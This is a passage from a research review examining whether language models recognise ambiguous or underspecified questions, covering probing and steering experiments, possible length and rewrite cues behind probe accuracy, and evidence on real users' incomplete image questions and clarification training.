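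*Trick or Neat* (2025) found a similar gap between probing and prompting on a dataset made deliberately difficult with changes such as reordered words and substituted synonyms. Models could not reliably identify ambiguity when asked directly, but probes on their activations sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy. Later work cites another 2025 study, by Park and Kim, as clear evidence that models encode ambiguity.

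A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two sets of examples, but not that the model uses that information. A probe could probably also learn to separate long questions from short ones, but that wouldn't show that the model uses length to decide whether to ask for clarification. A probe is also trained only to predict labels, so if a feature other than ambiguity predicts them, the probe may detect that feature instead.

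To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Zhang and colleagues steered the models by changing their activations while they responded to ambiguous questions that they normally answered. Changing only the one or three selected neurons made the models ask for clarification or decline in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Changing all the neurons in the layer raised this to between 54% and 93%. The reverse change made the models answer 17% to 56% of the questions on which they had originally asked for clarification or declined.

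This shows that the selected neurons can influence whether a model answers. It is weaker evidence that they represent ambiguity. The researchers chose the direction of the change by comparing activations for ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with those for clear questions it had answered, after adding a suffix to reinforce each style of response. The direction therefore combines ambiguity with the decision to abstain. A useful control would be to apply the same change to clear questions. If the model then abstained just as often, the change would be causing abstention regardless of ambiguity.

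### The signal may come from the wording of rewrites

The clear questions in these probing experiments were edited versions of the ambiguous ones. For AmbigQA, the researchers paired each ambiguous question with an annotator's rewrite, so "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA works similarly, for example by adding "in Russia" to "Who was the president in 1989?" The clear version is longer in both examples, and the first rewrite also corrects the grammar. The two datasets may share these cues, so a probe that relied on them could do well on both.

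Length is a more serious concern because the single "ambiguity neuron" that Zhang and colleagues identified in Mistral 7B, number 2070, has the same number as a neuron with unusually large activations in Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few fixed neurons have enormous, nearly constant values at particular tokens, especially the first. In Mixtral 8x7B, these were neurons 2070 and 3398, and one value reached about 7,000, while the median was about 0.3.

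Suppose a neuron has a value of 5,000 at the first token and close to zero at all the others. Its average is 500 over a 10-token question and about 385 over a 13-token one. A probe that read only this neuron could estimate the length of the question and classify short questions as ambiguous. It could do this even from an early layer. Sun and colleagues found the large values at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, and the accuracy of the ambiguity probes levelled off before layer 5.

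Neither study proposes this explanation, which is an untested inference. Both models represent each token with 4,096 numbers, so a neuron picked at random from Mistral would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching one of Mixtral's two. However, length alone probably can't explain an accuracy above 90%, since many ambiguous questions must be longer than some of the rewrites. Mistral also has large values at punctuation and at words such as "of" and "and", so the average would reflect some of the wording as well as the length.

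Zhang and colleagues tested their small probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which are mostly clear, and the probes classified 89% to 99% of them as clear. A probe that measured only length would also pass this test if most TriviaQA questions were longer than the ambiguous ones. Comparing questions of equal length would be a better check.

### Trained classifiers do best when the clear questions are rewrites

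Results from several studies fit the suspicion that rewriting makes the task easier. All of them use AmbigQA, but for their clear questions, some use search engine queries that annotators judged clear, and others use the annotators' rewrites of ambiguous questions.

| Study | Method | Source of the clear questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ten prompted models | Search queries | 51–62 |
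| Su and Cardie | Ten prompted models | Rewrites | 54–62 |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Classifier trained to predict which questions need clarification | Search queries | 59 |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | GPT-3, fine-tuned on balanced data | Rewrites | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probes | Rewrites | 91–95 |

The figures for Su and Cardie and for Krasheninnikov and colleagues are averages of two accuracies, one on ambiguous questions and one on clear questions. The trained classifier's 59% is its accuracy on all questions together, which is below the 60% it would have scored by calling every question ambiguous.

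Prompted models have about equal difficulty telling ambiguous questions from clear rewrites and from clear search queries. Trained classifiers do far better on the rewrites but hardly beat a constant guess on the search queries. We would expect this if the rewrites contain cues that a classifier can learn from labelled examples but that a prompted model is unlikely to use.

The comparison is imperfect because the studies use different models, and the trained result on search queries comes from one classifier, whose training labels may have followed a different standard from the test's. The labels for search queries are also harder to predict. Whether a question has two answers can depend on facts the annotator had to look up, such as whether two competitions share a name, and annotators may disagree about how unlikely a reading must be before they ignore it. A rewrite, by contrast, usually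 states a year, a place or a full name. These details make a question more specific, so a classifier that looks for them isn't relying only on style. But it could still ask for clarification of "What is the capital of France?", which is clear without them.

Training the same probe on ambiguous questions and clear search queries would show how much the rewrites contribute to its score. If the probe still scored above 90%, most of this doubt would disappear.

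### Two meanings are different from a missing detail

Most synthesized requests lack a fact, and a model may process a missing fact differently from a word with two meanings. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch to compare the two. In a collection of recipes and a collection of simple children's stories, they replaced pairs of words with a single invented word. Some pairs were unrelated, so that "structalade" could mean either marmalade or structure. Others were similar, so that "papango" covered both mango and papaya, much as "fruit" does.

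The researchers then gave the models sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one", and replaced "one" with one of the original words. If a model resolves the invented word to one meaning, its activations should move towards those for the original word with that meaning. The activations did this in the middle layers for invented words with two unrelated meanings, but hardly moved for the general words.

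Regneri and colleagues offer two explanations. A general word may stay general inside the model when the rest of the text doesn't require more detail, or the two original words may be so similar that any movement is hard to detect. The second is plausible, since the word vectors for mango and papaya had a cosine similarity of 0.90 before the replacement.

If the first explanation holds for larger models, they could have trouble noticing deleted details. A model has to choose between two meanings of "bank" to predict the next words, but it can continue after "the customers who spent the most" without deciding how many customers to list. Clarification training would therefore have to teach it to check whether the number is there. But the experiments tested six-layer models on single words, so the results can't show how a large assistant represents an incomplete request.

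In the second DUST experiment, Wildenburg and colleagues had already tested how larger models interpret whole sentences, without mentioning underspecification in the prompt. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", followed by a statement that either Danny or Andrei had a telescope. Both statements fit that sentence, but only the one about Andrei fits "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope". A model that detected the ambiguity would prefer one statement over the other more strongly after the unambiguous sentence.

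None of the models showed a significant difference. This could mean that they assigned a single interpretation to the ambiguous sentences, or that they failed to interpret even the clear ones. They also did badly when only one statement was right. With no linking phrase between the sentence and the statement, only Llama 2 7B chose the right statement significantly more often than chance. The same models had done better at labelling which of two sentences was underspecified. These were mostly base models from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment matters now mainly because it separated labelling a sentence from interpreting it.

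### What people leave out of their own requests

A model trained on synthesized requests should also work on requests that real users left incomplete. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 such requests, all questions about images from Korean online communities. One person asks "How do I remove this?" about a metal fitting that stayed in the ceiling after a hook came off. Another asks whether there are more than "those 3 baby dragons" without naming the video game.

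GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the user had left out, and three annotators checked the results. The first question now describes the white ceiling hook and its metal fitting, and the second names the game and the quest. Models scored higher with the rewrites:

| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
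| GPT-5 nano | 21.2 | 43.0 | 21.7 |

The scores are the percentage of points an answer covered from a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to 55.6, still below its score on the rewritten questions without search. Choi and colleagues suggest that a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for, so a model must first work out what the user is asking about. In a smaller test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, the gains ranged from 3.2 to 6.6 points.

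Unlike a deleted fact, much of the information missing from these questions is still available in the image. The rewrite instructions told GPT-5.1 to put visual information into words, and to search the web only to verify names that the question implied. So a model could often recover what the user left out by looking more carefully instead of asking. The larger gain for the smallest model supports this, since larger models are probably better at working out what "this" refers to. A model trained to ask about every vague pronoun would interrupt users with questions that it could answer from the image.

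Many of the questions had an answer that the asker had accepted. Early filters removed most of the questions that were easy for models, and annotators later removed items with unclear questions. Only 0.76% of the 86,052 candidates remained. The collection therefore probably overrepresents hard questions that a knowledgeable person can answer without further information. It is good evidence of how people phrase requests, but not of how often an assistant needs to ask for clarification.

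Choi and colleagues didn't test models trained to ask clarifying questions. Their data would suit a minimal-pair test, because removing the image often makes a question unanswerable without changing its wording.

Two results from earlier sections come closer to a transfer test. CIGAsk was trained on financial questions with a detail deleted, and it rarely asked for clarification on the real search queries in NQ Open, so it may have missed most of the ambiguity there. Pranav and colleagues trained an image assistant on artificially shortened descriptions, and it helped people who wrote their own requests, but this supports transfer only in what to ask, not in when to ask.

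### Does training bring out an ability or add a trigger?

Clarification training may teach a model to act on ambiguity it can already recognize, or it may teach a new association between certain wording and asking a question. On unfamiliar requests, the model should ask wherever it could already recognize ambiguity if the first explanation is right, and wherever the wording resembles the training data if the second is.

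Steering supports the first account, at least for behaviour. Changing three neurons made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on about half of the ambiguous questions it normally answered, without further training. Together with the high ask rates of models instructed to ask, this suggests that training doesn't need to teach a model how to ask for clarification. It is much less certain that the model can already recognize when to ask. An average accuracy of 51% to 62% leaves little existing ability for training to bring out, at least on questions like those in AmbigQA.

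APA's results also favour the first account. Its training questions came from AmbigQA, where people wrote the ambiguous questions, so the trained Llama 2 model can't have learned GPT-4o's rewriting style from them. The model still beat a policy of always asking for clarification by 3 to 18 points of F1 on five other test sets.

The strongest evidence that models learn a trigger is the contrast between rewritten and naturally clear questions. Trained classifiers reached about 90% accuracy where the clear questions were rewrites, but the one trained on search queries did no better than always guessing the same answer. CIGAsk's low ask rate on NQ Open also suggests a trigger, because one learned from financial tables would rarely fire on general questions. However, the low rate could also reflect appropriate restraint, since the published figure doesn't separate ambiguous queries from clear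 ones.

The models learned from only a few examples on AmbigSQL, which fits both accounts. A model that already recognized missing information might need only a few examples to start acting on it, but a model could learn an obvious surface cue just as quickly. The effect of the training mixture doesn't distinguish the accounts either. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used fewer clear questions, the model asked for clarification more often on both clear and ambiguous questions, which would happen whatever feature it used to tell them apart.

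The two accounts can both be partly right, because the ability that training brings out may itself be shallow. Su and Cardie's models changed their judgements when passages were added, in ways that often had little to do with whether the question had one reading. If fine-tuning taught such a model to ask for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would bring out an existing ability, but the model's requests would still often have little to do with real ambiguity. Comparing the model's judgements before training with its requests for clarification afterwards would help test this. If training draws on the earlier judgements, the trained model should ask for clarification on the same clear questions it had wrongly called ambiguous.
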